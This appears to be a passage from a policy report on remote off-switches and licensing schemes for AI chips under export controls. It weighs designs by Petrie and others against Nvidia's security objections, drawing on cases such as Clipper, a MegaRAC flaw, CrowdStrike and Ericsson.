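In this example, a buyer starts at 10%. The values of d in the table are guesses based on how hard each kind of function is to find.

| Hidden function | Chance of discovery by now (d) | Estimate after no discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker that regularly sends messages | 80% | About 2% |
| Dormant kill switch in the firmware | 30% | About 7% |
| Dormant kill switch in the silicon | 5% | About 9.5% |

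Many companies monitor their network traffic closely, so the lack of any report of a hidden tracker or kill switch in Nvidia chips is good evidence against a tracker that regularly sends messages. It is only modest evidence against a dormant kill switch in the firmware, because few people have the skill and time to search the code, and those who work for governments may not publish what they find. It is almost no evidence against a very small hidden circuit in the silicon.

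For a switch hidden in firmware or silicon, the 10% starting point affects the result more than the search does. Someone who thinks Nvidia would never risk its business on a secret switch might start at 1% and stay close to it. A Chinese military planner who expects the worst might start at 50% and, under the same assumptions, would still be at about 41% for firmware and 49% for silicon. Two careful people could therefore make opposite decisions about buying an H20 based on the same lack of evidence.

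## How could a remote off-switch be built on purpose?

Several researchers have published designs for an off-switch that a GPU's owner would know about from the start. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist, wrote or co-wrote the most detailed ones. The designs range from a firmware update for existing chips to a sealed box that can permanently disable a GPU if somebody breaks in.

### A command or an expiring permission?

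A simple off-switch would wait for a command. If a regulator learned that a GPU was in Shenzhen, it would send the chip a signed message to stop. Honest owners would hardly notice the off-switch, because their chips would never receive the message and would keep running if the network failed. But a smuggler could defeat it by unplugging the network cable. Petrie (2025) rejects this design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because nobody can reliably send a signal to chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

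The alternative is to give each chip a permission that expires, which also works at isolated sites. The regulator can then stop a chip by not renewing its permission. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, like the pedal a train driver has to keep pressing.

Honest owners also lose the use of their chips if a permission isn't renewed, perhaps because the regulator's servers are down or an official is slow. Petrie's designs use permissions despite this risk.

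### Offline licensing by firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version of an idea called offline licensing. Each licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It names one chip, has a serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. A chip with the new firmware would follow these steps:

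1. When the chip starts, it looks in its permanent memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. As the chip runs, it subtracts cycles from the allowance. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.
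5. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

Each licence names one chip, so an owner cannot use it on thousands of GPUs, and has a higher serial number than the one before, so nobody can use it twice. The regulator's public key is inside the firmware, which Nvidia signs, so an owner cannot substitute a different key.

Petrie counts clock cycles because every AI chip can already do this and the aim is only to turn chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues list other possible measures, such as energy use and memory traffic, and suggest that tracking several would make tampering harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organization RAND that would slow the chip to 1% of its performance instead of stopping it completely.

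Licences can reach the chip by any route, so the system can work at an air-gapped site. The owner could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and carry the licences in on a disk. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests a data diode, a one-way link that would let licences into the site but no data out.

The design needs signed firmware, a version floor and memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie quotes a product brief in which Nvidia says that one H100 model has signed firmware and a version floor, and infers that it must also have the protected memory. The brief is better evidence of a version floor than the Linux kernel documentation, but it concerns the firmware stored on the GPU's board. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so a licence check there would need similar protection.

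### How long could a smuggled chip keep running?

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. If a GPU runs steadily at 2 GHz, or 2 × 10^9 cycles per second, the licence lasts

10^15 / (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

Suppose a company in Malaysia runs 10,000 of these GPUs around the clock, and the regulator lets each chip hold one spare licence. The company would need about 1,730 new licences a day. A million chips would need about 173,000 a day, or two per second, so issuing them would have to be automated.

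The company then secretly ships 3,000 of the GPUs to Shenzhen. Unplugging a chip erases the rest of its current licence, because Petrie's design does not save a partly used allowance, but the chip keeps its spare licence. If the regulator has already stopped issuing licences to these chips, they will run in Shenzhen for 5.8 days.

They could run longer if the regulator found out later. Suppose they run in Shenzhen for a time D before the regulator stops renewing their licences. If each licence lasts for a time L and a chip can hold s spares, the longest a chip can run there is

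T = D + (s + 1)L

With one spare, the last part is 11.6 days. If the regulator takes 90 days to notice, the total is about 102 days. The speed of detection therefore matters much more than the length of the licence, so a licensing system would work best alongside location checks or inspections.

An owner could also save up licences before moving the chips. With ten spares each, the chips could run for 64 days after the last renewal. Petrie suggests that the regulator should issue new licences only after attestation proves that the chip has used the old ones.

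Shorter licences would stop smugglers sooner but leave honest owners with less protection against renewal delays. If the regulator's servers failed, an honest company with one spare licence per chip could keep working for 5.8 to 11.6 days. A smuggler could keep working for just as long after the regulator stopped renewing their licences.

The chip's memory sets another limit, because the chip has to record each licence it uses in a way that the owner can't undo. Petrie guesses that there may be only tens or hundreds of spare fuses for this. If a chip had 100 and each licence used one, 5.8-day licences would exhaust them in 19 months. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random number with each request and accept only a reply that included it. This would save the fuses, but an isolated site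 would have to send data out each time it requested a licence.

### Getting the firmware onto the chips

Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, and that deployment could begin within a year. He expects the work to be simpler than building Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. He does not report a working prototype.

Nvidia could install the firmware on new chips at the factory and raise the version floor before selling them. Chips already in use would be much harder to update. Petrie suggests legally requiring their owners to install the update, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures might persuade a cloud company that wants more chips, but a smuggler who already has a thousand H100s would not install the update.

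The firmware design also can't withstand a determined physical attack. According to Petrie and Aarne, interfering with the power supply can make some chips accept firmware they should reject. Petrie hopes such attacks would be too expensive or unreliable to use on thousands of GPUs. That is plausible if the attackers are smugglers, at least for many of them, but much less so if the attacker is a government laboratory.

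### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to withstand such attacks by building the licence check into the silicon thousands of times. Each "security block" is a small circuit that does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. If its permission runs out, the block stops working and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

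Each block has its own allowance of operations, which starts at zero whenever the chip is turned on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner sends it to the regulator. The regulator sends back a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, then adds to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it performs.

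This removes a weakness of the firmware design. A smuggler has to unplug a GPU to ship it, which resets all its allowances to zero. When the GPU restarts, the blocks generate new random numbers, so saved licences are no longer valid. The GPU could not do any useful work in Shenzhen without a new licence. The main design also stores no secrets on the chip, so an owner who took it apart would find nothing they could use to sign a licence.

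The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Issuing the licences would be a larger task. In one calculation, Petrie assumes that each block receives two licences a day, which would come to 200 million a day for the company with 10,000 GPUs.

Each renewal would also send data out of the building, so a one-way link would not be enough. Petrie estimates about 10 kB per chip, but 10,000 random numbers of 16 bytes each come to 160 kB, so his estimate fits a chip with only about 600 blocks. He acknowledges that owners of air-gapped sites may object, since somebody could hide stolen information in the outgoing data.

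If licences lasted only half a day, a one-day outage would stop every honest owner's chips. Petrie therefore recommends licences that last for days, with a satellite link or hand-carried disks as backup.

Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret non-government project that has a budget of about $1 billion and wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Stopping a state is a more ambitious goal. He proposes mixing several kinds of block so that one flaw can't unlock everything. Some of these blocks use no cryptography and instead compare parts of a licence with a long secret stored in the chip.

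Ansari thinks spreading the blocks across the chip is a weakness because no protective boundary surrounds them. Petrie considers it the main defense because an attacker would have to make thousands of tiny, precise changes to every chip. Testing would be the best way to settle this, but nobody has built the design yet. Designers would also have to ensure that no useful calculation could bypass the blocks.

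### Region locking

Region locking disables a chip if its location can't be verified. Brass and Aarne's 2024 study for IAPS compares it to printer cartridges that work only in one part of the world. The study also suggests a milder version that would limit some of the chip's abilities, such as its communication with other GPUs, until the owner explained the problem. It does not describe how to build the lock.

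A region-locked chip could measure its distance from landmark servers and shut down if it is too far away. An owner might be able to impersonate the landmarks, as in other designs where the chip does the timing. The regulator could instead do the timing and renew offline licences only for chips that pass the location check. If the regulator checked every day and each chip had one spare 5.8-day licence, a diverted GPU would run for at most about 12.6 days.

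Errors in the location check do much more harm if failing it can lock a GPU. If the check only guided investigations, an honest company with a slow connection might have to answer some questions, but with region locking it could lose the use of its GPUs. The regulator could wait for several failures before acting, but that would give smugglers more time.

IAPS's cost estimates cover only the location checks. Critics cited by Transformer call IAPS's six-month estimate for the firmware unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. This objection is weak for location checks, which can use keys already in the chip, but stronger for a lock that has to resist physical attacks, because that would probably need new chip hardware.

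### A sealed box that can disable the GPU

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system called FlexHEG. A "guarantee processor" would sit between the GPU and the outside world and check what the GPU does. Both would be inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor could enforce a licence, a location rule or a limit on the computing power used to train a model, and several governments might have to approve any change to the rules.

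The remote off-switch is in the guarantee processor, which could, for example, block the GPU if the owner failed to install a firmware update every three months. Petrie and Aarne would enforce updates through expiring licences that specify the oldest firmware version the chip may use. An owner who refused an update would lose use of the GPU when the current licence expired.

The enclosure protects this off-switch from an owner who tries to remove it. For example, its walls could contain a fine electrical mesh whose resistance changes if somebody drills through it. A battery would keep the sensors working while the server was unplugged. If the sensors detected tampering, the system would erase the secret keys and could also disable the GPU permanently.

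Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to build a remote off-switch. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the GPU, and manufacturers could add them to existing designs without changing the main chip. Antifuses are tiny elements that start disconnected and can be permanently connected. Activating thousands or millions of them would make the chip unusable, but they would have to be built into the silicon. A more experimental idea is to put a small amount of heat-producing material on the chip's surface.

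Only tampering with the enclosure would trigger the permanent shutdown. Petrie and colleagues separate it from the guarantee processor so that neither a regulator nor a hacker could use it to destroy GPUs remotely.

A sealed box causes problems in a data center. A B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the box without giving an intruder a way in. Technicians would ideally never open it, which makes repairs difficult if it holds several GPUs. A false alarm could also destroy an expensive chip.

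Petrie and Aarne outline an outside research program, costing $10 million to $100 million, to develop a working version for leading AI chips. It would use the server's network card as the guarantee processor. The enclosure would only reveal tampering, so the budget does not cover the part that disables the GPU. Evidence of tampering is useful if inspectors can visit the site, but it would do little about a GPU in a hidden data center in Shenzhen.

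One early prototype uses detailed measurements of power consumption. IBM and Private Machines also sell sealed cryptographic processors that respond to tampering, and four of these processors have the highest rating under a US security standard. Researchers have not publicly broken these products, although they did break an older IBM model. Engineers would have to adapt the technology to the size and heat of an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

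### The designs compared

| | Firmware licensing | Embedded off-switches | Region locking | FlexHEG enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in current chips | Signed firmware, version floor and some fuses | No security blocks | Keys for signed replies | Processors that might run the checks |
| Needs new silicon | No | Yes | Only for a stronger lock | For antifuses, but not for capacitors |
| Estimated time | Up to 1 year | Years | 6 months for the location firmware, which critics dispute | 1–3 years for a box that shows tampering; 3.7–7.9 years if built into new chips |
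| Estimated cost | None given | About 0.5% of the chip's area | Location checks only: from under $1 million in total to $12.5 million a year | $10–100 million, without permanent disablement |
| Strongest opponent it might resist | Smugglers without an advanced laboratory | A secret $1 billion project; perhaps a state | Depends on the lock | Well-funded groups; states are the goal |
| Built so far | No reported prototype | Paper design | Location replies on H100s, but no lock | Power-measuring prototype |

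### Where the feasibility reviews disagree

The main disagreement is whether to start with existing chips or wait for new ones. O'Gara and colleagues find designs that need major changes to AI chips less promising, because such designs could take years to reach production while the number of uncontrolled chips keeps growing. They especially value methods that work on chips already in use, though they say research on licensing is at an early stage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more skeptical of quick solutions, concluding that an emergency shutdown would probably require manufacturers to harden chips at the factory and equip them with something like operating licences.

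Ansari's review classes hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into new chips. Their estimate ends when older chips are no longer useful for training the most advanced models, though those chips could still do a lot of other work.

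These estimates are compatible with Petrie's estimate of one year for firmware, because they concern protection against stronger opponents. Firmware could be enough against a cloud company that has a reputation to protect and wants to buy more chips. The case for hardened silicon is much stronger against a smuggler, who has physical access to the GPU and loses its full value if it stops working. Regulators could still begin with firmware, since Petrie designed the licences to work unchanged with later hardware.

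The reviews also differ on the main obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that designing a shutdown that resists an adversary may be hard. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept a foreign power's control over their chips. Both obstacles are serious, and solving one would not solve the other. For example, sharing control among several governments might ease the political objection, but it would not make the lock harder to break.

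Ansari argues that tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic, so governments should follow nuclear inspectors in aiming for hardware that reveals tampering. This approach makes sense for a treaty that allows inspections. Petrie and Aarne agree that such hardware is enough for checking how chips have been used, but say that guarantees about future use also require a way to disable the chips.

It would be much simpler for governments that cooperate to unplug the data center and let others confirm this by measuring its power use or taking thermal images. This would also stop any other computing in the building, but it would not need new chips.

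### Representative Foster's licence plan

By 2025, Representative Bill Foster had suggested a law to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. TrendForce described this as technically harder than tracking. The Chip Security Act covered only tracking, and a draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, it would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and somebody would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. The summary does not say who would issue the licences, how long they would last or what the chip would connect to.

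Whether the plan works could depend on when the GPU has to pass the check. If the check applied only when a GPU joined an outside network, a smuggler could avoid it by keeping the GPU offline. A check that the GPU had to pass before doing any work would be much stronger, especially if the licence expired and the GPU had to pass again. If the check happened only once, a company could pass it in Malaysia and then ship the GPU to China.

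A new law could require Nvidia to add licensing to chips it has not yet sold, but smugglers could still avoid updating the ones they already have. If Congress passed such a law in 2027 and Petrie's estimate is right, the first chips with licensing firmware could be on sale in 2028. Chips with the protection built into the silicon would probably not replace today's models in the most advanced AI work until the early or mid-2030s.

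## Is every remote-disable path a vulnerability?

Nvidia's main objection to an off-switch is that it would be dangerous, whether or not engineers could build a good one. In August 2025, its security chief, David Reber, made an argument that comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hackers or hostile governments can seize a control that is built into a chip.
2. One control covers the whole fleet, so a single failure can stop every chip.
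3. Nobody can patch a flaw in hardware, so the danger lasts as long as the chip does.

Therefore, hardware controls of this kind are always a bad idea.

Nvidia spends much of its post arguing against "secret" backdoors and switches that work without the user's knowledge. Secrecy adds its own dangers, so a good argument against a secret switch may be weaker against the disclosed switches that researchers have proposed.

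Reber also lists systems that use Nvidia's GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles. Few of them contain the advanced data-center chips that licensing proposals cover. But a hospital could rely on a cloud AI service that runs on those chips, so shutting them down could still harm people who don't own any.

### What the Clipper chip showed

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. It encrypted phone calls with a strong cipher developed by the National Security Agency, but also gave investigators with legal authority a way to listen.

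Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Investigators who intercepted the call could read the serial number, ask both agencies for their halves of the chip's key, and use the combined key to decrypt the call.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that people could use the encryption while blocking the government's access. The receiving chip was supposed to refuse any call without a genuine access block, but its check was weak. With a prototype card containing a related chip, a user could get a meaningless block accepted in about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for a phone call but might be acceptable for email or stored files. With 60 cards, it would have taken less than 45 seconds.

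Blaze's method did not let outsiders eavesdrop. He pointed out that it could make users safer by removing the access block as a target. The government made much the same point in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* and added that its researchers had known a determined user could defeat the access feature.

Blaze's finding is therefore poor evidence for Reber's claim that hostile outsiders could exploit a built-in control. The closest GPU equivalent to what Blaze found would be a smuggler keeping a chip running without a licence. That possibility is a good reason to doubt that an off-switch would work, but it does not show that an outsider could use the switch to stop an honest owner's chips.

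Other parts of Blaze's work support Reber's argument more. In his retrospective *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) called the government's growing database of keys a very attractive target for eavesdroppers, though he does not mention anyone breaking into it.

Blaze also considered a chip that would destroy itself after receiving too many false access blocks. This would have made his method harder to use, but an outsider could then have destroyed an honest user's chip by adding noise to the line. A GPU that locks itself when it detects possible tampering has the same problem, because a more sensitive lock is harder for the owner to bypass but easier for someone else to set off.

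Misuse of the two systems would also do different kinds of harm. A spy with stolen Clipper keys could have listened to calls for years without anyone noticing. If somebody misused a GPU off-switch, the owner would notice immediately and, if the shutdown was reversible, would lose working time but no secrets.

Even Clipper's commercial failure is weak evidence about security. Blaze thinks the system would have failed regardless of his discovery, partly because it required expensive hardware when software could encrypt data for almost nothing. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it.

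### When an attacker takes over the control

Most data centers already have a remote off-switch, the management controller, and attackers have found a way into some of these controllers. More than a dozen server manufacturers use controller software called MegaRAC, made by the American company AMI. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw, which scored 10 out of 10 for severity, on several machines, including HPE's Cray XD670, a server that holds eight GPUs.

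According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, an attacker could install malicious firmware, permanently damage parts of the server, or make it restart endlessly. An attacker who reached one controller might be able to do the same to every other controller on that management network. A search found about 1,000 controllers exposed to the public internet that might have the flaw.

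Eclypsium knew of no attacks at the time. Three months later, on June 25, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first management-controller flaw on the list. Federal agencies had until July 16 to fix it or stop using the affected products, according to the government's vulnerability database (NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*).

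This is strong evidence for Reber's premise that attackers can seize a built-in control. The controller was a documented product with a login, and AMI had already patched a similar flaw in 2023. But CISA did not say what the attackers did, so the listing is not evidence that anyone has used the flaw to shut down a data center. Owners who kept their controllers on a separate, restricted network were much safer than the roughly 1,000 who left them exposed.

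A GPU that needed an expiring licence would be harder to attack in this way, because it would only have to read a small file and check its signature, not listen for commands from the internet. An attacker might instead look for a mistake in the code that reads the file, or attack the regulator's servers so that nobody could renew a licence.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that tracking a chip does not require the power to disable it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that location software would use the same authenticated channels as attestation and could not slow or stop a GPU. Someone who took control of this system could learn or falsify the chips' locations, but the chips would keep working.

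This is a good defence of the bill, but some smaller risks remain. A flaw in the software could give an attacker other access to the server. An enemy who stole the database would learn where the most valuable chips were, and a false report could make an honest company look like a smuggler. The defence also doesn't apply to an off-switch, because it relies on there not being one.

### When someone steals the signing key

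Nvidia has already lost some of its signing material. In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into its network and took employees' login details and company data, as Nvidia acknowledged in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online*. The group threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed the cryptocurrency-mining limits from its RTX 30 gaming cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. The mining limits had become a reason to blackmail Nvidia, and an off-switch on far more expensive chips could attract more capable thieves.

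The leaked files included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Criminals used one to sign a driver that shuts down security programs. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* links this family of drivers to the Cuba ransomware group. A copy with Nvidia's signature appeared in a public malware collection that September, about seven months after the theft, although the certificate had been revoked.

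Windows used these certificates to verify that a driver came from Nvidia. Their theft is good evidence that a large chipmaker can lose control of signing material, and that a stolen certificate can remain useful long after it should have stopped working. But GPUs use different keys to check their firmware, and these accounts include no report that Lapsus$ stole those keys, so the theft is not evidence that anyone outside Nvidia can sign GPU firmware.

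The harm a thief could do with an off-switch's key depends on the design. If chips stop when they receive a signed command, the thief could stop them. If chips need a signed permission to keep running, the thief could mainly issue permissions that keep smuggled chips on. Honest owners could still lose the use of some chips if the regulator switched to a new key that those chips could not accept. But Reber's scenario of hackers turning off the world's GPUs fits the command design much better than the permission design.

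Nvidia's firmware-signing key already creates a similar risk. Anyone who stole it could sign an update that disabled GPUs, but customers accept this risk because they want security fixes. If every such path were unacceptable, Nvidia's update system would be too.

However, this reply doesn't show that a second path would be harmless. An owner can refuse an update, but an off-switch is meant to work even when the owner objects. A second path would also give attackers another organization to break into.

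### Splitting the approval

One way to make a stolen key less useful is to require signatures from several organizations. Suppose three organizations each have a 1% chance per year of losing their key to a thief. If a stop command needs one signature from one organization, the yearly chance that a thief can forge it is 1%. If it needs any two of the three signatures, the chance is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 0.03%.

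If it needs all three, the chance is one in a million.

For permissions, requiring everyone's signature can make things worse. Suppose each organization also has a 1% chance per year of a long breakdown that stops it from signing anything. If every permission needs all three signatures, one breakdown is enough to stop the chips, and the chance of that is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03, or about 3%.

Under a two-of-three rule, the chance of a stoppage is again about 0.03%, so the rule protects fairly well against both theft and breakdowns.

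These figures hold only if the organizations fail independently. If all three used the same signing software, one flaw might expose all their keys. Split approval also works only if the owner trusts the organizations not to act together against it. A Chinese company would probably see little difference between one American agency and three. Some designers therefore want several governments to share control, but a disagreement among them could then hold up permissions for everyone.

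### When the rightful operator makes a mistake

An off-switch could also fail even if its keys were safe and its operator was honest. CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organizations run on their computers. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that made Windows crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

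By then the update had affected about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) noted that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but that many of them ran critical services. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had been offline but did not repair those that had already crashed. By July 29, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number were back online.

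CrowdStrike's faulty update made the software read a 21st piece of information when the software supplied only 20, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st position.

CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the program, but the faulty update was a settings file, which went to everyone at once. A GPU licence would also be a small data file that arrived regularly from a trusted source. If the code that read licences had a similar bug, one badly formed batch could stop every chip that received it.

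CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and lets customers choose when to install them. A licensing authority could also release new licences in stages. With a million chips, it might send each new type of licence to 1% of them and wait a day before sending it to the rest. A mistake would then stop 10,000 chips, and the other 990,000 would keep running on their old licences.

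Staged release would not catch a fault that took weeks to appear. It also would not help if an official listed an honest company as a smuggler, because the system would be working as designed. A licensing authority could not let owners postpone renewal indefinitely, since smugglers would never renew.

### When a permission runs out

On December 6, 2018, mobile networks in several countries failed without an attack or a faulty command. Ericsson said the main cause was an expired certificate in two versions of its software that ran part of the networks (*Update on software issue impacting certain customers*, 2018).

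The failure lasted almost 23 hours in Britain and affected all 25 million direct customers of the operator O2, according to the regulator Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019). In Japan, it affected more than 30 million SoftBank subscribers, according to The Japan Times (2021).

SoftBank reported that the software had been running for nine months when all of its Ericsson packet switches, the machines that direct mobile data, failed at the same time in Tokyo and Osaka. Operators in 11 countries had the same failure. Having two centers protects a network from a fire at one of them, but the software in both had the same expiry date.

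This is the closest of the four cases to a fail-closed GPU licence. It is also the most worrying for honest owners, because SoftBank and O2 had done nothing to cause the shutdown and, since a date triggered it, could not have negotiated to prevent it.

Giving small groups of chips different licence expiry dates would limit how many stop during a short breakdown of the renewal system. Suppose a million chips have 30-day licences that expire evenly over the month. About 33,000 chips would stop on each day of a breakdown, so a two-day breakdown would stop about 67,000. If all the licences expired on the same day and the breakdown included that day, all million chips would stop.

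Spare licences would also keep honest owners' chips running through a short breakdown, but they would do the same for smuggled chips. Neither measure would help if the authority closed permanently, or if a breakdown outlasted the spare licences. The chips could also share a less visible expiry date. A thousand groups of chips with different renewal dates could all depend on one certificate belonging to the authority, and they would all have trouble when it expired.

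### Can a hardware flaw be patched?

Reber is right that hardware flaws are permanent when they are in the silicon itself, but much of an off-switch could be in firmware. Nvidia could fix a bug in a firmware licence check with an ordinary update.

Getting the fix onto servers could still take a long time. AMI had to send it to server makers, who had to adapt it and release it to their customers. Customers then had to take servers out of service to install it. Owners of Intel computers waited for fixes in the same way in 2017, and some older machines never received one.

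Reber himself cites the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor hardware that became public in 2018, as a model for how governments and industry should handle a vulnerability. But companies dealt with those flaws largely through software and firmware updates, without recalling the processors, so a hardware flaw is not always beyond repair.

His premise applies most strongly to the most secure designs. Nvidia could not repair a licence check built into the silicon, as in Petrie's embedded off-switches. A firmware lock is easier to repair but also easier to defeat, and no published design fully avoids this trade-off.

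### What a failure might cost

A rough estimate of the average yearly loss multiplies four numbers:

average yearly loss = chips affected × hours lost × value of a chip-hour × yearly probability

Suppose one key controls a million GPUs, an hour of work on each is worth $3, and a failure stops them all for 72 hours. The failure would cost

1,000,000 × 72 × $3 = $216 million.

If the chance of this is 1% a year, the average loss is $2.16 million a year, or about $2 per chip. All these numbers are made up for illustration. The probability is the hardest to estimate, because four well-known failures in different industries do not give a rate for a system that nobody has built. At 10%, the average loss would be ten times as large.

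Now suppose the regulator divides the chips into 1,000 groups of 1,000, each with a separate key that has the same 1% chance of failure.

| | One shared key | 1,000 separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that one failure stops | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of one failure | $216 million | $216,000 |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.01 | 10 |
| Average yearly loss | $2.16 million | $2.16 million |
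| Chance per year that every chip stops | 1% | Almost zero, if the keys fail independently |

The average loss is the same with separate keys or one key, but the worst case is much larger with one key. With separate keys, about 10 groups would fail in a typical year. A year with more than 20 failures would occur less than once in 500 years, so the yearly loss would almost never exceed about $4.3 million. With one key, most years would have no loss, but a single failure would cost $216 million.

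In practice, separate keys would probably reduce the average loss too. A company that lost 1,000 GPUs for three days could rent others, but if a million GPUs stopped together, there might be none to rent, and each lost hour would cost more. A single key to a million chips would also be worth more to a thief, so people would try harder to steal it.

The table's assumption that the keys fail independently is questionable. Servers with MegaRAC had separate passwords, but one flaw in their shared software let attackers bypass them all. If there were a one in 500 chance each year of a flaw that exposed all 1,000 keys, the yearly chance of losing every chip would be a fifth of what it is with a single key, but still well above zero.

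The $3 also leaves out harm to anyone except the chip's owner. After the Ericsson failure, Computer Weekly reported that O2 was considering a claim for up to £100 million in damages. That is the same order of magnitude as the $216 million in the example, although a claim is not a measured loss. Neither figure would include the harm if a hospital lost a system it needed for emergencies.

Permanent damage would change the estimate most. If each GPU cost $30,000 to replace, destroying a million of them would cost $30 billion. Even at a 0.1% chance per year, the average loss would be $30 million a year, about 14 times as much as for the three-day shutdown. This is a strong reason to make any remote shutdown reversible and to ensure that no remote command can physically destroy a chip.

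### Does the risk rule it out?

The evidence supports the moderate version of Reber's claim, that a remote-disable path adds risk. Attackers have broken into management controllers and stolen Nvidia's signing certificates, and mistakes by CrowdStrike and Ericsson stopped customers' machines on an enormous scale. These companies were large and experienced, but a GPU licensing authority would be new to the job. Its system would also be a target for foreign governments as well as criminals.

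A remote-disable path can carry risk and still be acceptable. Rejecting every such path for its risk would also rule out management controllers and signed updates, which Nvidia supports and its customers depend on. People accept the risks of those features because they are useful, so an off-switch should be judged by its benefits as well as its risks.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. If an off-switch made most of those chips useless to the buyers, an average loss of a few million dollars a year could be a reasonable price. If smugglers could easily bypass it, as Clipper's users could, honest owners would carry the risk for little benefit.

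Reber's argument is strong against a design in which a single key can permanently disable every chip and nobody can repair the mechanism. Split approval, small groups, staggered dates and reversible shutdowns all make an off-switch less dangerous than that. But they do not reassure a buyer whose main fear is that someone else has the authority to shut down its chips. If a Chinese company expects Washington to use the switch in a crisis, better security only makes it more certain that the switch will work.
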